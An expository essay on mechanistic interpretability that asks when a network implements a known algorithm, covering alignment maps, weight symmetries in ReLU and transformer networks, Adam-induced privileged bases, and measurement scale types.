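# When a neural network can be said to implement a known algorithm: which transformations the claim may allow

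## What is claimed when a network is said to implement an algorithm?

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple non-linear function to them. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network follows, and much of the field of mechanistic interpretability consists of attempts to recover them afterwards. Successful attempts often end with the claim that "this network implements that algorithm". For example, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to compare pairs of objects and concluded, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, that it "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured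 algorithm".

An implementation claim states that a given network carries out a given algorithm, not merely that it gives the same outputs. The algorithm's variables are rarely directly visible inside a trained network. They appear, if at all, after someone has rewritten the network's internal numbers in another form. Some rewriting seems harmless, but enough of it might make almost anything appear.

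### Same outputs, same algorithm, same weights

To say that a network implements an algorithm is to claim that both work by the same steps, whatever numbers are used to carry them out. This is a stronger claim than that two systems give the same output on every input. It is weaker than the claim that two systems have the same weights, in which case nothing about their computation differs.

A network can produce the same outputs as an algorithm without implementing it. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, uses the example of the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length that joins all the points on a map. One program finds it quickly by a clever method, while another tries every possible set of links and becomes hopelessly slow on large maps. The two programs always give the same answer, but hardly anyone would call them the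 same algorithm. Requiring identical program text would be too strict, since adding a comment or a blank line would then make a new algorithm.

A network's weights correspond to a program's text. Two training runs that start from different random weights end, in practice, with different weights even when they reach the same accuracy, so if implementing the same algorithm required identical weights, nearly every network would implement a different one. Such a standard would also explain very little. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every network has a trivial explanation, its trace, which is the full record of the arithmetic it performs on one input. The trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. But it is long and unilluminating, and nobody could use it to say that a network and a schoolchild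 add in the same way.

An implementation claim has to describe what happens inside the network while leaving out most of the arithmetic. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) splits such an explanation into a "what", which is the algorithm, and a "where", which is a mapping that specifies which states of the network correspond to which states of the algorithm. Most of the problems with these claims come from the mapping, though the people who make them tend to emphasize the algorithm.

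### Hierarchical equality

The hierarchical equality task from psychology illustrates the difference. A subject sees two pairs of items and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching items or neither does. For items w, x, y and z, the correct answer is (w = x) = (y = z), where the middle equals sign compares the yes-or-no values of the two brackets. The answer is yes for AABB, where both pairs match, and for ABCD, where neither does. It is no for AABC and ABCC, where only one pair matches. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recount that humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task and that pigeons have not. Some researchers thought the task required an architecture that manipulates symbols, and expected neural networks to fail at it. Networks can learn it, which leaves the question of how they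 do it.

At least three procedures give the right answer on every input.

| Procedure | What it works out on the way | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | L: are w and x alike? R: are y and z alike? | Answer yes if L and R agree |
| Left equality first | L only | If L is yes, answer whether y and z are alike; if L is no, answer whether they differ |
| Look-up table | Nothing | Find the row for w, x, y, z and read off the answer |

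With ten possible items the table has 10,000 rows, which is clumsy but perfectly correct.

Comparing such procedures with a network requires a common way to write them down. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) treats a task as a function from inputs to outputs and an algorithm as a hypothesis about how something solves the task. It represents the algorithm as a graph of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Some variables hold the inputs, one or more hold the output, and the inner variables lie between. Given the inputs, a fixed rule computes each of the other variables from those that point to it, following the arrows to the output. In the graph for "both equalities", w and x point to L, y and z point to R, and L and R point to the answer. In "left equality first", L, y and z point to the answer. The look-up table has no inner variables,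 and all four inputs point straight to the answer.

The graphs give identical answers, but they differ in what happens when someone overwrites a variable. On the input AABC, L is yes and R is no, so the answer is no. If R is then set to yes and the rest of the computation runs as usual, the answer becomes yes. The "left equality first" graph has no R, so it yields no such prediction. An implementation claim adds statements of this kind, about what would happen if something inside were different, to a claim about outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard build their whole account of implementation on such statements.

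An algorithm written as a graph specifies some variables that a network must contain, but doesn't rule out others. A network that computes both equalities therefore also satisfies the "left equality first" graph, which omits R and treats the remaining work as a single step. Every network with the right outputs satisfies the look-up graph, because that graph has no inner variables to match. Someone who says that a network "merely looks up the answer" usually also means that the network contains neither L nor R. Whether that is true depends on how widely one may search for them.

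### Where the variables are

A network has no parts labelled L and R. For each input, a layer holds a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the hidden state. Sometimes the hidden state is easy to interpret. Geiger, Harding and Icard set the weights of one small network by hand so that, for inputs of 0 and 1, its first hidden layer compares the items directly. Two neurons represent L. The first holds w − x if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same with x − w. Another two neurons represent R by comparing y and z in the same way. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 0, 0). The first two numbers differ, so w and x differ, and the last two are equal, so y and z are equal.

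*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which contains a fuller version of this network, describes simplifying a network into an algorithm in three steps. The first discards neurons that correspond to no variable in the algorithm, the second merges neurons that jointly represent one variable, and the third merges the many numerical values into the few that the algorithm uses, here yes and no.

Trained networks are seldom so tidy, and an even smaller example from the 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues shows what can go wrong. The task is logical AND: given p and q, each 0 or 1, say yes only if both are 1. The network has two hidden neurons, with values

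h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q  and  h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network adds the values of its two neurons, subtracts 1.8, and outputs yes if the result is above zero. The result is 0.08 for p = q = 1 and negative for every other input, so the network correctly computes p AND q. But each neuron's value is a mixture of both inputs, so neither neuron holds p alone. Geiger and colleagues matched p with the first neuron and q with the second, then replaced the first neuron's value with its value on another input (an interchange intervention). The network's output then differed from the algorithm's.

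They traced the failure to the choice of axes. The numbers h₁ and h₂ locate a point in a plane, and the axes used to measure its position form a basis. The neurons supply one of many possible bases. The factors 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so turning the axes by 20 degrees makes the point's coordinates exactly p and q. In the turned basis, every intervention has the effect the algorithm predicts. The network had stored each input as a distributed encoding, a pattern over several neurons that also carry other variables.

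An alignment map performs this kind of rewriting. Sutter and colleagues define it as an invertible function, one for each layer, that turns the hidden state into a list of the same length in which the algorithm's variables occupy separate coordinates. Some coordinates may be left over. The map must be invertible so that an experimenter can rewrite the state, change the coordinates that hold L, translate the result back into neuron values and let the network continue. For the AND network the map is a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles. Other invertible linear maps may also stretch and shear. The definition also allows nonlinear functions, including ones as complicated as a large network.

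The admissible class is the set of maps that a researcher allows, and choosing it determines which differences the claim will ignore. In geometry, for example, the point (3, 4) lies at distance 5 from the origin. A quarter turn takes it to (−4, 3), which is also at distance 5, because distance is invariant under rotation, though the first coordinate is not. Doubling the first coordinate instead moves the point to (6, 4), at a distance of about 7.2, so distance is not invariant under stretching. Similarly, if an implementation claim permits every rotation, it must hold for both or neither of two networks that differ only by a rotation of their hidden states, with the next layer's weights adjusted to match. Networks that a standard counts as the same form an equivalence class. If only outputs matter, all networks that solve hierarchical equality are in one class, whereas if weights matter,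 each set of weights has its own class.

### When are two algorithms the same?

Computer scientists and philosophers have found that it is also hard to say when two algorithms are the same. The comparison therefore leaves freedom in how we treat the algorithm, not only in how we treat the network, as the discussion so far has suggested.

Discussions usually start from a distinction between three questions about a machine, which the vision scientist David Marr explained in *Vision* (1982) using a cash register. The first is what the machine computes and why. The register adds, and addition suits its purpose because, for instance, the order in which goods reach the till should not change the bill. The second is how the machine does this. The answer specifies a representation of numbers and an algorithm that works on it, such as decimal digits added from the right with carrying. The third is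 what physical device carries out the algorithm. Marr notes that a child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register in quite different hardware, and that researchers had built a computer from a children's construction set that runs the standard unbeatable method for tic-tac-toe.

Marr's levels correspond roughly to outputs, algorithm and weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over whether different networks learn the same solution to comparisons that mix up levels of abstraction. The correspondence is imperfect because neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and the physical level, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). Marr also put representation at the same level as the algorithm, because how a system represents information affects which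 steps are easy for it. Decimal notation, for example, makes it easy to recognise a power of ten but hard to recognise a power of two, and binary does the reverse. An alignment map changes the representation, so a very permissive map may change part of what Marr would have counted as the "how".

Marr gave no test for deciding when two descriptions at his middle level describe the same algorithm. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn looked for one. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn (1984) distinguishes weak equivalence, where two systems share only their input-output behaviour, from strong equivalence, where they also use the same algorithm. Strong equivalence presupposes what he calls a functional architecture, the set of operations a system performs directly rather than through smaller steps, because without that set there is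 no fact about what counts as one step.

Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines the strong relation between two procedures by three conditions. The procedures must give the same outputs, each intermediate state of one must have exactly one counterpart in the other, and whenever one procedure goes from a first state to a second, the other must go from the first state's counterpart to the second's. A program that finishes by adding n and one that finishes by adding 2n − n always give the same results, but they fail this test because they pass through different sequences of states. The pairing of states is already a map between the procedures, and Buller's definition does not restrict how complicated it may be.

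As a practical test, Pylyshyn proposed looking at the resources a computation uses. Some ways of storing a table let a machine find an entry in about the same number of steps however long the table is. When a Turing machine imitates that method, it has to move along a tape, so the number of steps grows with the square of the number of entries. Because of this difference in growth, the Turing machine is not directly running the same algorithm, even though its outputs are the same. Psychologists can apply the idea to people by measuring reaction times. In a 1966 experiment that Buller describes, Saul Sternberg showed subjects a list of one to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. Answers took longer for longer lists, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. This suggests that people scan the whole list even after they have found the digit, although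 stopping there would produce the same answers.

Pylyshyn regarded a matching resource profile as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. For many networks, the profile does not help identify the algorithm, because a standard feed-forward network performs the same number of multiplications for every input, whichever of the three procedures for hierarchical equality it follows. But a researcher can read and overwrite the network's hidden states directly, which Sternberg could not do with his subjects.

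There may be no test for whether two programs express the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation that would provide one, but Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such relation exists. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Most textbooks give a version that divides and keeps the remainder, so 18 and 48 become 12 and 18, then 6 and 12, which gives the answer 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so the same pair becomes 18 and 30, then 18 and 12, 6 and 12, and finally 6 and 6, which gives the same answer.

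Mathematicians call both the subtracting and the dividing versions "the Euclidean algorithm", but the subtracting version takes more steps, and a child who has not yet learned division can carry it out. Whether the two count as the same algorithm can even depend on the programming language. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, which makes the two programs the same. Blass and colleagues dismiss an all-purpose notion of sameness as "pie in the sky" and conclude that the answer varies with the purpose. Somebody who has to run the program cares about its speed, while a mathematician who wants to extend the method to polynomials cares about the underlying idea.

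Their objection rests on more than differences of taste, because an equivalence relation has to be transitive: if a is the same as b, and b the same as c, then a is the same as c. Blass sorts exam papers by splitting the pile into small stacks, ordering each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the ordered stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if one stack holds the whole pile. A slight change in stack size hardly makes a new algorithm, yet a series of slight changes turns mergesort into insertion sort. If those two count as different algorithms, sameness is not transitive and does not divide algorithms into equivalence classes.

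This argument from examples means that computer science has no ready-made standard of sameness for implementation claims. Anyone can still define a relation for a particular purpose, and some differences remain clear, such as that between a procedure with an R in it and one without.

Two recent proposals try to do without a single yes-or-no relation of the kind Shore wanted. Doubrovinski replaces it with a distance between programs that compute the same function. Two such programs are close if a chain of simple rewriting rules turns one into the other, where each rule must preserve the behaviour of every program. A rule's complexity is the length of its shortest description. The distance is the complexity of the most complex rule in the chain, using the chain that keeps this value lowest. If complexity were ignored, a rule designed for the purpose could connect any two programs for the same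 function, and having the same algorithm would mean only having the same outputs. Doubrovinski proves that the distances have no upper limit. He also proves that no computer program can estimate them, even roughly, for functions defined on infinitely many inputs, so the measure clarifies the concept but can't be used as a general tool.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two algorithmic descriptions as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. As a test case, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures that check whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of them sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They tie each description to a chosen level of abstraction because, they report, the definition otherwise yields pathological equivalences. The definition doesn't require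 a separate theory of what an algorithm is, but which networks fit a description still depends on which maps between network and description are allowed.

### Which maps should count

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class C of allowed maps. A system implements an algorithm if one can rewrite the system's variables with a map from C, then group and simplify the rewritten variables to get the algorithm. They call the dependence on C significant and leave open which class is right.

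One of their examples shows how much this matters. A circuit for hierarchical equality has two inner variables. D₁ records whether the first pair is alike, and D₂ holds the final answer, computed directly from all four items. The output copies D₂, and D₁ has no influence on anything. The circuit does not store whether the second pair is alike, but that can be recovered from D₁ and D₂, which agree exactly when it is. Replacing (D₁, D₂) with (D₁, "do D₁ and D₂ agree?") is invertible, so it loses no information, and it turns the circuit into the "both equalities" algorithm.

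The circuit implements that algorithm if every invertible map is admissible. But to hold "the first pair is alike" at yes, an experimenter must both fix D₁ and rewire D₂ so that it compares only the last two items. The experiment may then be building a new circuit rather than examining the original one. Geiger, Harding and Icard raise the worry that such operations may be unnatural, but they do not settle it with a rule. A rule that admits no rewriting would reject the AND network, whose variables become visible after a 20-degree rotation. If every invertible map is admitted, any network can be matched with any algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues prove under fairly weak assumptions. The question is therefore which class of maps between a network and an algorithm should count.

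## Which changes to a network leave its computation exactly as it was?

Some changes to a network's weights leave its output the same on every input, because a later step cancels their effect. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these changes, which are called symmetries. If two sets of weights differ only by a symmetry, it is hard to see how one could implement an algorithm that the other does not.

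### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Take a hidden neuron that multiplies its input by 2, applies a ReLU and passes the result on through a weight of 3. The ReLU, a very common nonlinear function, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. An input of 5 becomes 10 inside the neuron and contributes 30 to the next layer. With weights of 4 and 1.5 instead, the same input becomes 20 and still contributes 30, while an input of −5 contributes 0 either way. In general, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c, so an input weight a and an output weight b can become ca and b/c:

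(b/c) · ReLU(cax) = b · ReLU(ax).

A negative c changes the computation, because the neuron would then be active on different inputs. Reordering the neurons leaves the computation unchanged as long as each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, since the next layer only adds up their contributions.

In the hand-set network for hierarchical equality, the input 1, 0, 1, 1 gave the hidden state (1, 0, 0, 0), with L in the first two neurons. If we double the first neuron's incoming weights, halve its outgoing ones and swap it with the third neuron, the hidden state becomes (0, 0, 2, 0), but the network's answer to every input stays the same. The first two neurons are no longer both zero exactly when w and x are alike, but some pair of neurons still has this property.

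Which changes cancel depends on the nonlinear function. The table combines cases from Zhao and colleagues with some from Kim's *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026).

| Function applied to the hidden neurons | What cancels, besides reordering |
|---|---|
| None (a purely linear layer) | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | A separate positive rescaling of each neuron |
| tanh, an S-shaped curve | A change of sign in any neuron |
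| GELU, a smoothed ReLU | No rescaling |
| SwiGLU, which multiplies one set of values by a second set, the gate | Rescaling of the first set, with the gate left alone |

For ReLU networks, reordering and rescaling do not always cover every change that preserves the computation. A neuron that computes ReLU(ax + b) with a = 0 outputs zero whether b is 0 or −1, but neither reordering nor rescaling can change one of these values of b into the other. Zhao and colleagues describe experiments in which such hidden symmetries become rarer as layers get wider and more common as networks get deeper.

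The ReLU row omits rotation because rotating the hidden state before a ReLU can change what the network computes. For example, a ReLU turns the two-neuron hidden state (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). No adjustment of the next layer's weights can make up for the rotation on all inputs.

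### Attention and the residual stream

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, allow more freedom in other places. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Every layer reads this list and adds its own result to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, by multiplying their residual streams x and y by matrices Q and K. The product of the two vectors determines how much the first token draws on the second:

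score = (Qx)ᵀ(Ky) = xᵀQᵀKy.

Q and K affect the score only through their product QᵀK. For any invertible matrix A, replacing Q with AQ and K with (A⁻¹)ᵀK leaves this product unchanged, because Aᵀ and its inverse cancel. For example, a query (2, 3) and a key (1, 1) have a score of 5. If A divides the query's second coordinate by 10, the key's second coordinate is multiplied by 10, and the new vectors (2, 0.3) and (1, 10) still have a score of 5.

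The head then multiplies each token's residual stream by a value matrix V, takes a weighted average over tokens and multiplies the result by an output matrix O. Averaging is linear, so replacing V with BV and O with OB⁻¹ changes nothing for any invertible B. Reordering the heads also leaves the computation unchanged. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that plain attention has no further symmetries except at unusual weights, such as when two heads have the same QᵀK. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) calculates that the remaining freedom amounts to half of the query and key weights in a model with one full-sized head, and to 1/(2H) of them if H smaller heads share the same total size, or about 4% for twelve heads.

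Rotary position embeddings, which many recent models use, remove most of the query-key freedom. They mark a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its query and key through angles that grow with the position, each pair at its own rate. This puts a position-dependent rotation between Qᵀ and K, so A cancels only if it commutes with all of these rotations. Tran and colleagues prove that this leaves one rotation and one uniform scaling per pair. For a head with 128 coordinates, the number of free parameters falls from 16,384 to 128. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom. Some models also normalise queries and keys with learned scale factors, and *WUSH-KV* (2026) shows that little more than a change of sign in each pair then remains. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that in grouped-query attention, where several query heads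 share one set of keys and values, the heads in a group must also share A and B.

The residual stream has a rotational symmetry that runs through the whole network. Before a layer reads the stream, many transformers apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation preserves that size, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and this step depends on the choice of axes. Leaving the division aside, gains of 1 and 2 change (3, 4) to (3, 8). If a quarter turn comes first, (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), the gains make it (−4, 6), and turning back gives (6, 4). The gains can be folded into the next layer's weights by multiplying the weights that read each coordinate by its gain. The rest of RMSNorm then commutes with every rotation.

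*SliceGPT* (2024) states this as a theorem. If every matrix that writes to the stream also applies a rotation, and every matrix that reads from it first undoes that rotation, the transformer's output does not change. The rotation must be the same from the input embeddings through all layers to the output, as *ARO* (2026) emphasises, because the layers add their results to one shared total.

LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates. This removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so only rotations that keep this direction fixed are symmetries, according to *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024). But *SliceGPT* also gives a way to move the subtraction into neighbouring weights, which converts the network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm, where any rotation is allowed.

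### Privileged bases

A basis is privileged if the network or its training gives its axes a role that other directions lack. Functions such as the ReLU privilege the neurons because they act on each neuron separately. In an RMSNorm transformer with folded gains, no operation acts separately on each coordinate of the residual stream, so there is no theoretical reason to expect individual coordinates to be special. In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, a feature pointing in a random direction should contribute only about 3% of its size to each.

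Trained models did not fit this expectation. Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They measured the effect with kurtosis, which indicates how heavy a distribution's tails are and is 3 for a bell curve. A stream without special axes should have a kurtosis of about 3. Theirs was far higher, but randomly rotating the same values brought it down to almost exactly 3.

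Elhage and colleagues then ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors as explanations for the outliers. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred axes. To test for rounding errors, they randomly rotated the weights of a finished model. Its loss, about 3.02, changed far less than it does between training runs with different random starts. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. The outliers then appeared in the axes in which the layers do their arithmetic, but not in those of the stream. This left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the remaining possible cause, though they did not consider that proved.

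The direction of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes, because Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. If the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the first points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0) and the step is proportional to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old axes. Plain gradient descent moves along (3, 4) in either case.

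In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam and stayed level with that value under gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis, but only in a small model. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), which tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, likewise finds that large separate learning rates for individual weights are crucial for outliers.

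Future networks may not have these favoured axes. *MUON+* (2026) says that Adam and its variant AdamW are still dominant, but that developers trained production models such as Kimi and GLM with a newer algorithm, Muon. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) considers models that depend on two matrices only through their product, and proves that rotating the pair at the start of training doesn't change the product learned with Muon or gradient descent, but generally does change the one learned with Adam.

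### A minimum tolerance

The AND network described earlier has no nonlinear function in its hidden layer, so rotation is an exact symmetry there. Turning its hidden state by 20 degrees gives a second network whose neurons hold p and q, with output weights of 1.28 and 0.60 instead of 1 and 1. Both networks compute 1.28p + 0.60q − 1.8 and output yes if the result is above zero. But "the first neuron holds p" is true only of the second network. An implementation claim should not depend, as this one does, on the coordinates used to write down the computation.

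The symmetries preserve more than outputs. One fixed map takes each hidden state of the first network to the matching hidden state of the second, and all the numbers are identical past the point where the change cancels. Every intervention on one network therefore has an exact counterpart in the other. In the ReLU example, setting the neuron to 10 in the original has the same effect as setting it to 20 in the rescaled version. So the what-if statements in an implementation claim are true of both networks or of neither. The argument needs this stronger match because, if equal outputs were enough, a look-up table would count as the same algorithm as "both equalities".

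Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, reach a similar requirement, which they call the architectural floor. A claim must treat every symmetry that the architecture allows at that point in the network as a mere change of description. They apply this requirement to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. In attention without rotary embeddings, the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) can become (1, 0) and (1, 10) without affecting any score, yet the cosine of the angle between them falls from 0.71 to 0.10. The problem remains with rotary embeddings, because different pairs of coordinates can still stretch by different amounts. KeyDiff can therefore discard different tokens under two equivalent sets of weights. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that the method works, only that these angles explain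 the computation. They propose comparing two keys by the average squared change in score when one replaces the other, a measure that no symmetry alters.

Pruning can go wrong when it ignores changes to the weights that preserve the network's function. Engineers often delete the attention heads with the smallest gradients, assuming these matter least. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that rescaling queries against keys can put the heads in any order of gradient size without changing the function, provided none of the gradients involved is zero. In one sentiment classifier, two equivalent sets of weights led to deletions that differed in four of 22 heads. One pruned model was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%.

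One could reply that training produces one particular set of weights, not a random pick from an equivalence class, and that Adam favours some axes over others, so a claim about coordinates may be true and worth knowing. The choice of coordinates does affect later training. Singh trained pairs of transformers that began as the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. Under Adam, the two models in each pair diverged at the first step, and their query-key products ended up 56% apart. In the work on training trajectories, Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a partly trained model of 123.8 million parameters. Its validation loss barely changed, but after further training its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 points worse than that of the unaltered model.

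These results concern how weights arise and respond to more training, and don't show that the rotated or rescaled networks computed their answers differently before training resumed. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one set of weights is a fact about that set, but they want to see it recur across training runs before generalizing from it. Some claims about coordinates can pass that test, such as "models trained with Adam develop a few outlier coordinates", but a claim about coordinate number 700 probably can't. Adam treats all orderings of the coordinates alike, as Singh points out, so if the random starting weights also favour no ordering, chance decides which coordinates become outliers. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of a small language model, Pythia-70m, and found that their residual streams differ by rotations about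 as large as random ones. Knowing what a coordinate does in one copy therefore doesn't tell you what the coordinate with the same number does in another.

A privileged basis can suggest where to look for a variable, but it does not change which transformations the finished claim must allow. This minimum rules out some admissible classes that seem cautious. Allowing only single coordinates is too strict in the residual stream, where a rotation can spread a variable over all of them. Rotations alone are not enough at a ReLU layer. Suppose two neurons there hold a + b and a − b, neither ever negative. A 45-degree rotation separates a from b. Doubling the first neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights is an exact symmetry, but the neurons now hold 2(a + b) and a − b, and no rotation separates the variables. A researcher who wants to allow rotations at such a layer must therefore also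 allow a separate positive rescaling of each neuron before the rotation, or bring all neurons to a standard scale before searching.

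## Should the claim survive relabelling or stretching a variable's values?

A recoding changes the values of a single variable, whereas a rotation mixes the coordinates of a hidden state. A network that stores a number's logarithm instead of the number, or uses 0 for yes and 1 for no, has recoded a variable. If a recoding doubles a ReLU neuron's activation, the next layer's weights can cancel it exactly. The weights can't cancel most recodings this way, so the architecture's symmetries don't determine whether an implementation claim should survive them.

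Hierarchical equality tolerates a lot of recoding because the "both equalities" algorithm only checks whether two values match. Renaming the items doesn't affect the test w = x, provided the same renaming applies to both w and x. The second pair can use a different renaming. Swapping the codes for yes and no in both L and R also leaves the last step unchanged, since two values that agreed before still agree. If the codes are swapped in L alone, the last step must change to answer yes when the two stored values differ.

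### Scale types

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1930s, when a British committee debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensations. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what it meant to add sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which transformations of the numbers leave them serving the same purpose.

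| Scale | Example | Permissible transformations | What they preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Football players' numbers | Any one-to-one renaming | Sameness and difference |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any increasing function | Order |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | ax + b, with a positive | Ratios of differences |
| Ratio | Length | ax, with a positive | Ratios |

The ordinal row contains the monotone reparametrizations, which keep the order of the values but may change the distances between them. A statement that fails under a permissible transformation depends on the choice of numbers. For example, 20 °C is not "twice as warm" as 10 °C, because the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F.

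Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, explain where the scale types come from. A theorist first shows that some assignment of numbers mirrors certain relations among things, then works out which other assignments mirror them equally well. With rods, the relations are which rod is longer and what happens when two rods are laid end to end. If the joined rod must get the sum of the two rods' numbers, only the unit of length can be changed. Squaring the lengths would keep the order but not the sums, because rods of length 3 and 4 would get 9 and 16, which add to 25, while the joined rod would get 49. Stevens accepted any consistent rule for assigning numbers as measurement, but Luce and Suppes describe a later school that rejected this and wanted evidence that the relations hold.

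### Addition and multiplication

Logarithms turn products into sums. The natural logarithms of 3 and 4 are 1.099 and 1.386, which add up to 2.485, the logarithm of 12. Because the logarithm is increasing, a step that multiplies positive numbers also fits the claim "this step adds, up to monotone reparametrization".

A theorem by the mathematician János Aczél shows how many other operations fit the same description. Couceiro and Marichal (2011), in *Aczélian n-ary semigroups*, give its exact conditions. Take an operation ∘ that combines two numbers from an interval into another number in that interval. Suppose it is continuous, associative (the placing of brackets makes no difference) and cancellative (changing one input while holding the other fixed always changes the result). These conditions hold if and only if some continuous, strictly monotone function φ satisfies

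x ∘ y = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + φ(y)),

where φ maps the interval onto a range of numbers that is closed under addition. The interval must be open at one end at least. Nobody has to assume that the order of the two inputs is irrelevant, because that follows.

The proof builds φ much as one measures a rod by laying copies of a unit end to end. For multiplication of positive numbers, let 2 be the unit, so φ(2) = 1. Then φ(4) = 2 because 4 = 2 × 2, and φ(8) = 3 because 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. To find φ(3), start by multiplying five 3s, which gives 243. This lies between 2⁷ = 128 and 2⁸ = 256, so φ(3) lies between 7/5 and 8/5. Multiplying more 3s narrows the range towards the base-2 logarithm of 3, about 1.585.

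Recoding also turns less familiar operations into addition. If two independent events have chances p and q, the chance that at least one happens is p + q − pq. Recoding each chance p as −ln(1 − p) turns this into a sum, provided the chances are below 1. Luce and Suppes mention another case, the combination of velocities in special relativity, where two velocities of half the speed of light combine to give 0.8 of it.

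The theorem does not cover taking the larger of two numbers, which is not cancellative, since 3 and 5 give the same result as 4 and 5. It also excludes multiplication when zero is among the inputs, because multiplication is then not cancellative, and averaging, because it is not associative. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) notes as a general consequence that no operation of Aczél's kind can return x from x and x for every x, as averages and maxima do. Aczél also proved a parallel theorem for averages, which *On noncontinuous bisymmetric strictly monotone operations* (2026) restates. Under a monotone recoding, ordinary averaging becomes indistinguishable in kind from taking the geometric mean, although for 1 and 100 the first gives 50.5 and the second gives 10.

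So the claim that a step "adds, up to monotone reparametrization" means that it uses some continuous, cancellative and associative operation. This rules out averaging but doesn't distinguish addition from multiplication. Couceiro and Marichal note that φ is unique up to a constant factor. Anyone who claims that a step adds the stored values themselves can therefore only rescale those values by a constant factor, as on a ratio scale.

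That result applies one recoding to both inputs and the output. If each may have its own recoding, subtraction and averaging also become sums, but some operations still do not. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* notes that a monotone transformation can remove an interaction between two factors only when the lines on its graph do not cross. The lines do cross for the last step of hierarchical equality, which tests whether L and R agree. Changing R from no to yes changes the answer from no to yes if L is yes, and from yes to no if L is no. In an ordinary sum, a given change in one term always moves the total in the same direction, so no monotone recoding can turn this test into one.

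### Relabelling by powers of 3

Sums that wrap around behave differently. Addition modulo 2, for example, keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. The last step of hierarchical equality is addition modulo 2 if 0 stands for yes and 1 for no, and it is ordinary multiplication if 1 stands for yes and −1 for no. "Checks agreement", "adds modulo 2" and "multiplies signs" therefore describe the same step with its values labelled in three ways.

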